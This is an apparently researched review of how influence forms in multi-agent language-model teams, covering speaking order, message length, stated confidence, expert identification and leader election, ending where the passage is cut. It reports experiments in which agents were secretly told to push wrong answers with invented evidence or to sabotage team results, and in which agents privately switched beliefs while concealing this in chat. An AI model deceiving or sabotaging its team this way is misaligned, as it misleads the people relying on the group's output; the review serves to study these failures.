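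These debates have no majority, so they suggest that speaking first has some effect of its own and that outnumbering the strong agent doesn't explain everything Xu and colleagues found. They can't show whether competence matters, since the two agents were equally able and the topics had no correct answer. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold suggest two causes but tested neither. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first piece of information one receives. The other is the habit of agreeing, which models acquire when developers train them to please users.

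The effect of speaking order can also fade during a debate. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tried all six speaking orders for a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, all three agents leaned further right in the early rounds when the Republican spoke first, and further left when the Democrat did. This difference had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) found larger effects on a set of software-repair tasks. GPT-5.4's accuracy was 21% with one ordering of two agents and 31% with the other, and it ranged from 22% to 40% across orderings of a group of three.

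Later positions do better in some designs. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), all the agents answered at the same time and then read one another's answers in a list. Answers near the end of the list had more influence, and moving the correct ones there raised accuracy by more than 20 points for some small models. The agents had worked out their own answers before seeing anyone else's, so the order affected only how they weighed the list. In Xu and colleagues' debates, by contrast, the other agents saw the first answer before working out their own.

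Later speakers can also benefit from what they hear. In *AI Tour Meeting* (Kikuta, 2026), three agents with different tastes planned a day trip, rotating through the speaking positions. When their preferences conflicted, the group accepted proposals from the second and third speakers more often than those from the first. When their preferences matched, position made no significant difference. Kikuta explains that later speakers already knew what the others wanted, and notes that most of the first speaker's successful proposals came after it had asked. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that agents who spoke later had more influence on a shared budget.

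The advantage of speaking first seems greatest when the others have not yet committed to an answer and would learn little by waiting. A trip plan or a budget has to satisfy several parties, so it helps to hear from them before making a proposal. A factual question has one right answer, and the others can mistake an early wrong answer for it.

Scheduling is a useful test because the first speaker could push the others towards a slot that suits its own calendar. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gave each of five agents a private calendar and had three of them at a time agree on a slot for a meeting. Moving an existing appointment had a cost, and the study compared each agent's cost with its cost under the best possible schedule. First speakers averaged 1.84 units of extra cost and the others 1.86, a difference well within chance, so speaking first brought no clear advantage.

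First speakers gave away more about their calendars. Zou and colleagues estimate that the other agents learned about 4.7 slots' worth of private information from a first speaker and 3.8 from a later one. The first speaker has to propose times or rule them out before it knows how much the others will reveal. Each meeting had exactly one first speaker, so the comparison shows which agents lost more privacy, but not whether the group would have found a better slot if a different agent had spoken first.

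The number of messages didn't predict good scheduling either. When appointments differed in how costly they were to move, GPT-5.4 Mini sent a middling number of messages but had the highest extra cost of the seven models. It proposed slots about as often as the others but mentioned its own costs or constraints much less often (6.3% against 29.2%), so its teammates had less information when deciding whose appointment to move.

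## When one agent writes longer or more persuasive messages

Xu and colleagues told all their agents to be brief, so no agent could gain influence by writing more. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) let one agent write more than the others. They cite research on the babble hypothesis in people and test whether length alone also sways a language model.

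### One long message among five

In each trial one agent, the decider, read a question and the answers and reasons of five peers, then gave a final answer. Four peers answered honestly, each with a one-sentence reason. The fifth, the dissenter, had secret instructions to argue for a particular wrong answer as convincingly as it could, with made-up evidence if necessary. Its reason was one, three or five sentences long, or one or three paragraphs long. Ko and colleagues shuffled the peers' answers so that their order would not favour any peer. All six agents ran on the same model, either Qwen2.5 7B or the larger Qwen2.5 14B, both small by current standards.

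The largest effects appeared on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. Each question has an unambiguous version, whose text gives enough information to answer it, and an ambiguous version, whose correct answer is that there isn't enough information. When the dissenter wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points on both versions. The larger model's accuracy barely changed on the ambiguous version but fell by about 10 points on the unambiguous one. The table gives the larger model's results on unambiguous questions about gender, which it answered correctly 83.4% of the time when working alone.

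| Length requested from the dissenter | Words it wrote on average | Decider's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 53 | 81.4% |
| Three sentences | 76 | 79.8% |
| Five sentences | 117 | 77.5% |
| One paragraph | 111 | 77.2% |
| Three paragraphs | 254 | 71.9% |

The decider's drop follows the word count fairly closely. Asking for one paragraph happened to produce slightly fewer words than asking for five sentences, and the drop was about the same for both.

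Outside BBQ the effect was small. On exam questions from MMLU-Pro and on a test of choosing the right software tool, the decider scored 0.3 to 2.7 points lower with three paragraphs than with one sentence. Some of these losses amount to only a few questions. For example, the one-point loss on the social-science part of MMLU-Pro is two questions out of 200.

Ko and colleagues suggest that one wordy peer can do as much damage as extra dissenters. This is about right for the smaller model. On the unambiguous gender questions, adding a second one-sentence dissenter lowered its score by 3.5 points, and having a single dissenter write three paragraphs lowered it by 3.2. For the larger model, the second dissenter lowered the score by 16 points and the long message by 9.5.

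The larger model was easier to mislead when the text contained the answer, and one transcript may show why. The passage describes a man receiving counselling and a woman who is an experienced therapist and was able to help, and the question asks who provides the counselling. Several peers answered in one sentence that the woman does. The dissenter wrote five sentences arguing that there was not enough information, and the decider agreed, repeating some of its wording. Extra sentences give a dissenter room to raise doubts about something the text strongly implies. On an ambiguous question, the dissenter has to name a person without any evidence, and a longer message doesn't provide any.

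The decider's instructions also told it to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents", and it could not question those agents. Both probably made it easier to sway. The experiment measured influence over a decider that the researchers appointed, and no agent became a leader.

### Stronger peers and claims of expertise

Ko and colleagues also limited messages to one sentence and varied which model the dissenters ran on. With three dissenters among the five peers, the smaller Qwen model got 75.0% of the stereotype questions right when the dissenters ran on the same model and 69.7% when they ran on the larger Qwen model. On MMLU-Pro, its accuracy fell from 29.9% to 22.6%. The larger model got 78.9% of the stereotype questions right when the dissenters ran on the smaller model, compared with 69.4% when they ran on the larger one. With only one dissenter, the difference usually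 shrank to a point or two.

Competence therefore brought influence, but unhelpfully, because the more capable model made a better case for a wrong answer. The decider may also have responded to familiar writing, since the larger Qwen model often misled other Qwen models more than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o is generally the stronger model.

The researchers then told the dissenters to use one of three styles: presenting themselves as trustworthy experts, arguing from logic and evidence, or appealing to emotion. None of the styles had much added effect on the smaller model, and some slightly raised its accuracy. With the larger model, claims of expertise and appeals to logic lowered accuracy in every subject group of MMLU-Pro. All three styles lowered accuracy on the ambiguous stereotype questions, by up to 7 points, but none did on the unambiguous ones. This is the reverse of the pattern for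 length. The styles changed the average message length by only about five words, so length can't explain their effect.

### Bargaining over a budget

A negotiation shows whose wishes prevail, even though it has no correct answer. Anthis and colleagues had groups of five agents split a budget among four priorities on a topic in AI policy, such as privacy or deepfakes. Each agent represented a simulated person, whom it had interviewed beforehand. In every round each agent sent one message, and then another model, the Policy Writer, drafted a budget. The last draft was the group's decision.

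The researchers ran 5,947 negotiations with agents based on models from five developers. They randomly assigned each agent a target length between 5 and 100 words per message, a score from 1 to 10 for how cooperative it should be, and another for how analytically it should argue. Some agents also had instructions to state the person's preferred percentages, or to demand exaggerated ones. Influence was the similarity between the person's preferred budget and the final one:

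Similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences between the two budgets, in percentage points

If a person wanted a 40/30/20/10 split and the group settled on 30/30/20/20, the differences add up to 20 and the similarity is 90.

Writing longer messages, cooperating less, stating percentages and speaking later raised an agent's influence. Analytical argument made no significant difference. Among the models, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least. In a second run of 6,000 negotiations, which used only Google's Gemini models, Anthis and colleagues estimated the size of each factor's effect. The first two figures below are their estimated slopes multiplied by the full range of the instruction.

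| Change | Gain in similarity (points) |
|---|---|
| Target of 100 words per message instead of 5 | about 3.4 |
| Cooperativeness of 1 instead of 10 | about 3.1 |
| Stating the preferred percentages | 2.5 |
| Demanding exaggerated percentages | 2.1 |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 |
| Strongest Gemini model instead of the weakest | 1.3 |

These gains are larger than they look on a 100-point scale, because any two budgets on the same topic tend to overlap a good deal. The final budget scored 75.0 for similarity to the person's wishes, compared with 68.8 for budgets from groups in which that person had no agent. Having an agent in the negotiation added about 6.2 points, and sending the longest messages added more than half that much again.

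The effect of low cooperation fits what Xu and colleagues found when they told a strong agent to defend its answer. The results on percentages suggest that clear information also mattered. Exaggerated demands gained no more than accurate ones in the Gemini run, and significantly less in the main experiment. Late speakers could answer everyone else in the round, and their messages were the last the Policy Writer read before drafting. The experiment doesn't separate these two advantages.

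The study measured talkativeness and influence, but competence only loosely. It didn't test the models alone on a task with right answers, and a budget isn't better because it reflects one person's preferences. Still, when Anthis and colleagues compared models from one developer, telling an agent to write more increased its influence more than using a stronger model did. In a separate experiment with 746 people, 80% were at least moderately worried that participants might exploit tactics like this to gain undue influence.

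### Persuasive models in a hidden-role game

A group may follow a persuasive agent and still do badly. In *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's tendency to persuade is linked to how well its team does. They gave each model a 70-item questionnaire on situations such as negotiating and public speaking, and scored its choices from 0 (accommodating others) to 100 (pressing its own view). The models then played Werewolf, in which two of eight players are secretly werewolves who kill a player each night. By day, the survivors discuss who the werewolves are and vote someone out. The researchers capped message length so that wordiness would not drive the results.

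Models that scored as more persuasive on the questionnaire won between 40% and 51% of their games, while the more compliant ones won between 54% and 57%. The persuasive models also guessed other players' roles correctly less often. However, each model played only 72 games, so the best persuasive model won only two fewer games than the worst compliant one. The questionnaire scores also ranged only from 86.0 to 94.6, so even the "compliant" models mostly chose the persuasive option.

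Compliance seemed to help werewolves hide. The study ran six fixed line-ups for 20 games each. Werewolves won nine games in each of two line-ups with more compliant models in the role, and two games in each of two line-ups with persuasive ones. But GLM 4 and Doubao 1.5, both compliant, won nine games as werewolves in one line-up and only four in another. The persuasive werewolves in both of the worst line-ups were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, and GPT-3.5 is one of the oldest models in the study.

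Model ability is therefore a serious alternative explanation, because He and colleagues did not measure it separately. They also recorded who won and who survived, but not how often other players voted the way a particular agent urged. The results are some evidence that a more persuasive model does not make a better teammate, but little evidence on whether persuasive models sway the other players.

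### Sounding sure

Expressed confidence may not match accuracy, and Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) separated the two in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*. A model answered a multiple-choice question, read one-line replies from six simulated peers and answered again. In different versions, none, two, four or all six of the peers committed to an answer, and the rest said they were unsure. Whenever peers committed, half of them were right and half were wrong, so a peer's commitment did not indicate whether its answer was correct.

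Four small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, changed their answers on average 25.3% of the time when no peer committed, 31.2% with two committed peers, 31.5% with four and 34.9% with six. The models differed widely. Qwen2.5 7B rose from 7.4% with no committed peers to 30.1% with two and then hardly changed, while Llama 3.1 8B fell from 44.0% with none to 39.4% with six.

In this experiment, an unsure peer named no answer, so the model had nothing to copy from it. Qu and colleagues therefore compared taking a position with taking none, rather than a firm claim with a hedged one. They also counted every change of answer, including changes to answers no peer had proposed, so the figures only roughly measure the committed peers' influence.

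Hu and Qu, two of the same researchers, came closer to testing hedging in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026). They showed a model six lines endorsing a wrong answer. The model abandoned 57.4% of its correct answers when the lines were flat statements from numbered people, and 66.8% when named people said they were fairly sure. Hedging may not be the reason for the increase, because the hedged version also added names and a more conversational tone.

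Other results on stated confidence disagree. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect, and each changed its answer more often when its opponent was more confident. It's unclear whether the models responded to the confidence score or to better arguments that came with it. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) removed the score and found that groups settled on wrong answers just as often. The number of agents that already shared a mistake seemed to matter more than the score.

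A group that followed its most confident agent would rarely be following its most competent one. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that, before any discussion, the correlation between a model's stated confidence and whether it was right was at most 0.17. Two of its three models reported such uniformly high confidence that in more than half of the teams every agent gave the same confidence level. Discussion can make confidence an even worse guide. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents' confidence rose by about 10.5 points during debates that ended on a wrong answer and by 5.5 in debates that ended on a right one.

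### Length or content

The main objection to reading Ko and colleagues' result as babble is that longer messages usually contain more argument. Three paragraphs can hold several reasons, an invented source and a reply to the obvious answer. If those changed the decider's mind, the decider responded to content, even though it was bad content.

Ko and colleagues show that the dissenters wrote more, and that differences in length were minor in their tests of stronger models and rhetorical styles. But they didn't test longer messages with the same content. Anthis and colleagues assigned length at random and independently of tone and percentages, so a stubborn agent was no more likely to be a wordy one. But the longer messages could still include more reasons and more detail about the person's wishes. The Policy Writer had to reflect what the representatives said, so longer messages may have given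 it more to reflect. He and colleagues capped message length, but messages under the cap could still vary in length.

Hu and Qu ran a cleaner check. When they only asked a model to double-check its answer, it abandoned a correct one 10.3% of the time. When they added six neutral lines, such as a reminder to review the question carefully, the rate rose to 19.7%. When the six lines instead asserted a wrong answer, with no speaker named, the rate was 66.5%. Extra text had some effect without a claim, but the claim had a much larger one. Their test used short reminders, though, so it doesn't show whether a long argument beats a short one because of its length, which is the question about Ko and colleagues' dissenters.

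The controls in *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) would suit that question better. They replaced a persuader's reasoning with meaningless padding of the same length, with its conclusion repeated to the same length, or with another model's reasoning on the same question. If a repeated conclusion swayed the decider in Ko and colleagues' experiment as much as three paragraphs of argument did, that would be good evidence for babble in its strict form.

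Xu and colleagues prompted agents to be extraverted, which lengthened their messages without increasing their influence. Those messages may have been too short for length to matter, since Ko and colleagues found only modest losses until the dissenter had written well over 100 words.

### Long messages and frequent posts

An agent can also talk more by posting more often. In an open channel, this may matter more than writing longer messages, because each new post shows the others the agent's name and position again. Ko and colleagues' dissenter wrote once, Anthis and colleagues' agents wrote once per round, and the Werewolf players spoke once per day. None of these experiments varied how often an agent posted.

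Hu and Qu came nearest to testing this. They compared a wrong answer repeated on one, two, three or six lines with the same number of differently named people each giving it once. Repetition could be more persuasive than adding people, although the extra people should have mattered more if the model were counting votes. But the repeated lines all appeared in one block of text. An agent that makes the same point six times over the course of a conversation may have a different effect, especially if others reply in between.

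Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, varied one agent's share of the conversation. Ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, each speaking once per round, while one of them kept asserting a false answer. At the end, 44.8% of the other agents gave the false answer in private, compared with 0.6% in groups where nobody pushed it. To test whether a larger group dilutes such an agent's influence, the researchers also paired it with a single partner, so that it wrote half of the messages instead of a tenth. On the same questions, 45.6% of the partners and 39.3% of the other agents in groups of ten adopted the false answer, a difference that was not statistically significant.

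The agent posted 16 times in both settings, so only its share of the conversation changed. A larger share seemed to bring little extra influence, but in the larger groups other agents also adopted the false answer and repeated it, which partly offset the agent's smaller share. Adding two more agents with the same false answer tripled the number of messages supporting it and raised the final rate to 60.5%, though those messages came from three agents rather than one persistent poster.

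Huang and colleagues also found that much of this influence did not show in the chat. With three agents pushing the false answer, the others held it privately in 51.6% of their turns after hearing it but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. In a discussion of where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born, one agent had privately switched from Amsterdam to the false answer, Orchies. In the chat it only remarked on how many agents remembered Amsterdam and wondered what explained the discrepancy. Counting agreement in posts, as Wang and colleagues did on the pollution task, would miss a private switch like this.

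## Teams that are told which member is the expert

Except on the pollution task, where agents could see one another's scores, the agents described so far had no direct way of knowing which teammate was the most capable. A group may follow the wrong member simply because it can't identify the right one. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* by telling some teams who their expert was. This made almost no difference on two disaster-survival tasks. It helped a good deal on sets of hard questions, although the researchers put more emphasis on how far the teams still fell short.

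### How the teams worked

Each team had four agents and no assigned roles. Every agent first answered alone, so the researchers could measure its competence before the discussion. The agents then shared their answers and talked for exactly four rounds, each speaking once per round in a random order. Then each agent gave a final answer separately, and the majority's answer became the team's.

The random speaking order removed the first speaker's advantage that Xu and colleagues found, and equal turns stopped any agent from posting more often than the others. Pappu and colleagues measured competence and, less directly, influence, but they did not measure talkativeness because they did not analyse the length of each agent's messages.

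Three of their tasks come from research on human teams. In NASA Moon Survival and Lost at Sea, the team ranks 15 items, such as a first aid kit or a shaving mirror, by how useful they would be after a crash on the moon or a fire on a yacht. The error is the total number of places by which the items differ from their positions in an official ranking. Random orders have an average error of about 75, and a completely reversed ranking has an error of 112. In Student Body President, the team ranks four election candidates. This is a hidden profile task, like the one Rennie and colleagues gave their students.

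The agents on these tasks ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024. Some teams had four copies of one model and others had two of each. One agent on each team was the expert because it received the official reasoning about each item, so its advantage was better information rather than a better model.

In some runs, nobody told the team which agent was the expert. In others, the software announced that a particular agent had the most accurate ranking. It told everyone to start from that agent's whole ranking, to change an item only for a specific reason, and not to average the rankings. The researchers had tried several wordings, and this was their strongest attempt to make a team rely on its expert.

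### Failing to find the expert and failing to use it

A team can fall short of its expert because it never works out who that is, or because it knows and doesn't follow. Pappu and colleagues separated the two causes by comparing three errors:

Identification gap = team's error with the expert not named − team's error with the expert named

Leveraging gap = team's error with the expert named − expert's error alone

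| Task | Team's error, expert not named | Team's error, expert named | Excess over expert, not named | Excess over expert, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon Survival | 25.1 | 25.4 | 78.7% | 81.8% |
| Lost at Sea | 31.8 | 30.6 | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| Student Body President | 6.1 | 4.6 | 98.7% | 73.5% |

On Lost at Sea, the expert alone had an error of 20.0 in the runs where the team knew who the expert was. Naming the expert lowered the team's error by 1.2 but still left it 10.6 above the expert's, so about nine-tenths of the shortfall came from failing to use the expert. The percentage rose slightly, from 55.6% to 58.6%, because the expert also did a little better in the runs where the software named it. That difference is well within the margins of error, which are roughly 8 and 12 points.

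In Student Body President, by contrast, naming the expert removed more than 40% of the shortfall. In another version, the researchers split the hidden facts among all four agents and told the team who knew about which candidate. The team's excess error fell from 66% to 17%, which is no longer clearly worse than one agent holding all the facts. An agent can share a fact about a candidate in one sentence, whereas agents can disagree about where a signal mirror belongs in a ranking.

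To check whether discussion itself adds mistakes, the researchers also ran teams in which all four agents held the expert's information. Those teams had an error of 19.1 on Lost at Sea and 16.2 on Moon Survival, about the same as an expert working alone. Teams did worse when three of the four agents knew less. Those three also held three of the four votes, so the expert's ranking could win only if they adopted it.

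The researchers then used software to search for a better way to announce the expert in Moon Survival. The best version told agents that the safest strategy was to copy the expert exactly, and it cut the team's error from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone. Pappu and colleagues conclude that the wording of the prompt was not the real obstacle, since the team still did worse than the expert and had been told to give up most of its discussion. But the new wording closed two-thirds of the gap, so these agents will follow an expert if the instruction is direct enough.

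Knowing which agent was most able was not enough to make the others follow it. They needed something close to an order, and a developer who gives one has more or less appointed the leader.

### Compromise in place of deference

The researchers had Gemini 3.0 Pro label the turns in about 30 conversations per task in which the team knew who the expert was. The labels marked whether non-experts deferred to the expert or proposed a compromise between its ranking and their own, and whether the expert held its position or gave way. Two people checked 50 of the conversations and agreed with 94% of the labels.

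In one Moon Survival run, a non-expert wanted to move the portable heating unit up to 7th place. The expert refused because the crew would be on the light side of the moon and their spacesuits already controlled temperature. Another non-expert agreed that these points were valid and proposed 8th place as a compromise.

Some philosophers of authority hold that once a layperson recognises an expert, the expert's judgment should replace the layperson's own reasoning. The non-expert here instead treated the expert's judgment as one more opinion to weigh. This makes the team's answer worse when the expert is right. For example, if an item belongs 12th and the expert puts it there, but the others want 4th, compromising on 8th leaves an error of four places.

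The table gives the correlation between how often each behaviour occurred and how far the team fell short of its expert. A positive number means that teams showing more of the behaviour tended to fall further short.

| Behaviour | NASA Moon Survival | Lost at Sea | Student Body President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert defers | −0.44 | −0.06 | −0.68 |
| Non-expert proposes a compromise | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
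| Expert holds its position | −0.27 | 0.20 | −0.57 |
| Expert gives way | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.61 |

Teams did better when non-experts deferred and worse when they compromised or when the expert gave way. But none of the Lost at Sea correlations is statistically significant, and the one for experts holding their position has the opposite sign from the other two tasks.

The correlations may also overstate how much compromise increases error. Teams whose members start far from the expert's ranking have more to argue about, so they are likely both to compromise more and to end with a larger error. Xu and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of cause, at least for the expert's behavior, because the strong agent's influence rose when they told it to defend its answer.

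The labels depend on the reasons agents gave, which may not be their real reasons. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) made agents answer immediately after reading their peers' answers. Among agents that went on to change their minds, between 49% and 65%, depending on the model, had already settled on the new answer before writing any reasoning. When agents reconsidered a question without seeing peers' answers, the range was 13% to 35%. An agent may therefore have already decided when it writes a message that appears to weigh the expert's view carefully.

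Pappu and colleagues suspect that models compromise because developers train them to be agreeable. They didn't test this, which would have required comparing the models with versions that lacked this training.

### Larger teams and a saboteur

Larger teams fell further short of their expert. The researchers ran the three human-team tasks with two, four and eight agents. The correlation between team size and the shortfall was 0.32 to 0.46 when nobody named the expert and 0.42 to 0.59 when the software did. Squaring these correlations shows that team size is associated with roughly 10% to 35% of the variation in the shortfall.

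The researchers suggest that each added voice pulls the team further towards the middle, or that larger teams are harder to coordinate. The voting rule is a simpler possible explanation. In a team of two, a tie gives the expert a 50% chance of winning even if its partner never defers, while in a team of eight the expert has one vote in eight.

Extra members may add little in any case. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), teams of Qwen2.5 7B copies that debated each other levelled off at the equivalent of 1.2 to 1.8 independent agents, no matter how many copies were added. The limit was even lower for larger models and for models that reason at length before answering.

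Compromise also had a benefit. In a separate test on the two survival tasks, Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to make the team's result worse. No other agent had special information. The sabotaged teams did barely worse than ordinary ones at every team size. The researchers attribute this to the agents' habit of compromising, which weakens a saboteur's influence as well as an expert's.

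It is plausible that compromise protected the sabotaged teams, but there were only three runs per condition. The researchers labelled turns only in conversations with a named expert, so they didn't check this explanation. A reversed survival ranking is also easy to reject, because it puts the most useful items last. Ko and colleagues' dissenter, who argued at length for one plausible wrong answer, did far more damage.

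### The comparison with human teams

Pappu and colleagues contrast their agents with human teams, which matched their best member in older experiments once they were told who it was. Human groups that don't know who is best often fail to adopt that member's answer. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 human group chats about a logic puzzle with chats between small open models. In 47.8% of the human groups, the members' average score after the discussion was below the best member's score before it. For the model groups, the figure ranged from 22% to 41%.

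On this measure, the human groups were worse than the model groups at keeping a good answer. They did worst when all three members started with different answers and only one was right. Of those groups, 78.6% ended below their best member, compared with 50.9% of comparable model groups. But nobody in these chats knew who the best member was, so the figures don't contradict the older finding that people defer to an expert they can identify.

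Tak and colleagues also gave some agents the role of teacher and others the role of student. The teachers did not come to dominate the discussions, which became more rigid, and some teachers who had started with the right answer abandoned it.

A record of being right may be a more persuasive credential than a title. Batra and colleagues varied how they described the source of a message and found that a stated record of being right swayed all three of their small models more than a professional title did. This makes the survival results more striking, because the announcement there cited the expert's accuracy and the teams still didn't follow the expert.

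### The range of 6.3% to 41.1%

For the second half of the study, the researchers used teams of four different models and sets of 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA (short factual questions), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many disciplines. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

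Pappu and colleagues report that these teams fell short by 6.3% to 41.1%. Their abstract gives the upper figure as 37.6%, but the results and conclusion give 41.1%. The size of the shortfall depends heavily on what the teams are compared with. The last column of the table gives the share of questions that at least one member got right when working alone.

| Question set | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
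|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

The 41.1% comes from Humanity's Last Exam:

(47.5 − 28) / 47.5 = 0.41

A team could reach 47.5% by picking a correct member on every question that anyone got right, but in practice that requires the answer key. The team scored one point below GPT-5, the best single model on that set. Unaided teams came within two points of their best member on four of the five sets and fell more than ten points short on the other, MATH-500.

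In their conclusion, the researchers also state that teams fall short by 6.3% to 41.1% even when they know who the expert is, but that range comes from teams that did not know. For teams that were told, the same formula gives a range of 3.7% to 24.2%.

The unaided result on Humanity's Last Exam is some of the better evidence that agents can follow the most competent member without being told which one it is. Alone, the four members scored 29%, 15%, 14% and 12.5%. A majority vote without discussion scored 14%, and discussion doubled that to 28%, so the weaker agents seem to have adopted GPT-5's answers fairly often. The study doesn't show whether GPT-5 persuaded them with better arguments or with longer or more confident ones.

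On MATH-500, discussion did only slightly better than a vote (63% against 61%). The team included two of the oldest models in the study, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which may have been too weak to recognise a correct solution.

When told which member was the expert, teams beat their best single model on four of the five sets. Nobody could run a team this way in practice, because the researchers chose a new expert for each question, normally an agent that had already answered it correctly alone. Still, the results show how much a team gains from knowing whom to trust. On GPQA Diamond and MATH-500, the researchers used a single sentence to name one agent as the relative expert. Accuracy rose by 7 and 12 points respectively, leaving gaps of 5.8 and 4 points to the ideal.

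That is the reverse of Lost at Sea, where nearly all the shortfall remained after the team was told who the expert was. On three of the five question sets, failure to identify the expert accounted for more of the shortfall than failure to use the expert, though Pappu and colleagues treat failure to use the expert as the main problem throughout. A likely reason is that a question with one right answer has no midpoint to settle on. The models were also mostly stronger than the two in the survival tasks.

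The problem was harder to fix on Humanity's Last Exam. The announcement there told agents to treat the expert's answer as the default and to overrule it only after finding a concrete flaw. The team scored 36%, but would have scored 47.5% by copying the named expert.

The researchers also tried letting agents stay silent when they had nothing to add. In teams without a named expert, this raised the score from 63% to 71% on MATH-500 and from 28% to 31% on Humanity's Last Exam, but lowered it from 51% to 48% on SimpleQA. These results are weak evidence that the most capable member sometimes benefits when the others talk less.

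### Later work and newer models

Other studies from later in 2026 found the same limit with small models. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested 13 open models in teams of up to 30. On questions with a right or wrong answer, mixed teams beat their average member but not their strongest. On rough numerical estimates, such as finding an unknown quantity to the nearest power of ten, a mixed team of five small models beat all its members. Averaging works well when everyone is guessing and their errors partly cancel, but it works poorly when one member knows the answer.

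Visible scores can make up for some of this. On one machine-learning task, Wang and colleagues found that a team of ten agents sharing a forum averaged 79.0, against 69.1 for the best of ten agents working separately. The agents on the forum did not favour whoever was ahead, but they could check a result without having to trust its author.

Teams can also learn to work together. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3 practise on 15 competition problems. After each attempt, o3-mini reviewed the mistakes and proposed new ways of dividing up the discussion, and the team kept the ones that worked. On five sets of mathematics and physics questions, the team then averaged 66.7%. Its strongest member averaged 48.8%, and choosing a correct answer whenever any member had one would have given 59.0%.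 Teams can therefore exceed the ideal behind the 41.1% figure, since members can build a correct answer that none of them had at the start.

The extra computing explains part of the gain. The team ran up to ten discussions per problem, and a single model given about the same computing budget and the same steps reached 58.7%. The gain was largest on question sets where outside models could easily tell correct reasoning from incorrect.

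This team, which beat its strongest member, had something like a leader. The researchers appointed o3-mini to write the strategies and choose the final answer because it had the highest score on the practice problems. They didn't test a weaker member in those jobs, so it's unclear how much this choice mattered.

They used older models because newer ones score too high on several of the question sets for the effect of teamwork to be visible. The best evidence on current models comes from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 of them, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1. It scored each model only on tasks that model could solve alone, which separates teamwork from competence. The best score was 82.2 out of 100.

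The flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic drew out a decisive fact that only one teammate held in 74% to 94% of such tasks, compared with 9% for the weakest model in the test. They were much worse at standing firm when a teammate on their own side pressed for a bad split in a negotiation and threatened to leave, reaching the best deal for the team only 14% of the time. An expert that gives way like this would lose its influence even in a team that had correctly identified it. Wu and colleagues did not test whether these models defer to a teammate whom someone has named as the expert.

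## Choosing a leader by vote in controlled experiments

The teams in Pappu and colleagues' experiments learned from the software who their expert was, so they never had to choose one. An election requires a group to choose someone, and if every member also does the task alone, a researcher can check whether the group chose its best performer.

### Electing someone to answer for the group

Qian, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *To Mask or to Mirror*, recruited 748 people online and put them in groups of four, half of them men. Participants did a short form of the survival exercise Lost at Sea. Each person chose which item in each of five pairs would be more useful on a raft, and the group then discussed the pairs by text chat.

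After the chat, each person rated from 0 to 10 how much they wanted to lead, and the two with the highest ratings became the candidates. Everyone ranked the other members on a ballot. The winner then answered five new questions of the same kind, and each correct answer added to the group's bonus. The other three answered the same questions too, so the researchers knew afterwards who would have been the best choice.

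In 88 of the groups, members saw one another's names, avatars and pronouns. In the other 99, the software gave them animal names such as Bear and Cat.

### The optimal leader gap

The measure of a bad choice is simple:

Optimal leader gap = best member's score − elected leader's score

Qian and colleagues divide the gap into two parts. Self-exclusion is the loss when the best member did not give a high enough rating to become a candidate, and peer-exclusion is the loss when the best member was a candidate but the group elected someone else.

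Take an invented group:

| Member | Score out of 5 | Willingness to lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 8 |
| Caro | 4 | 7 |
| Dev | 2 | 5 |

Ben and Caro stand, and Ben wins, leaving a gap of 5 − 3 = 2 points. All of it is self-exclusion, because Ana was not on the ballot. If Ana had rated her willingness at 9, she would have stood against Ben. If Ben had still won, the gap would also be 2 points, but all of it would be peer-exclusion. If Ana had won, the gap would be zero.

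The formula attributes each loss entirely to one cause. In the first version, it attributes the whole loss to Ana's reluctance, even though the voters also passed over Caro, who would have scored one point more than Ben. Peer-exclusion therefore slightly understates the voters' mistakes.

### How well people chose

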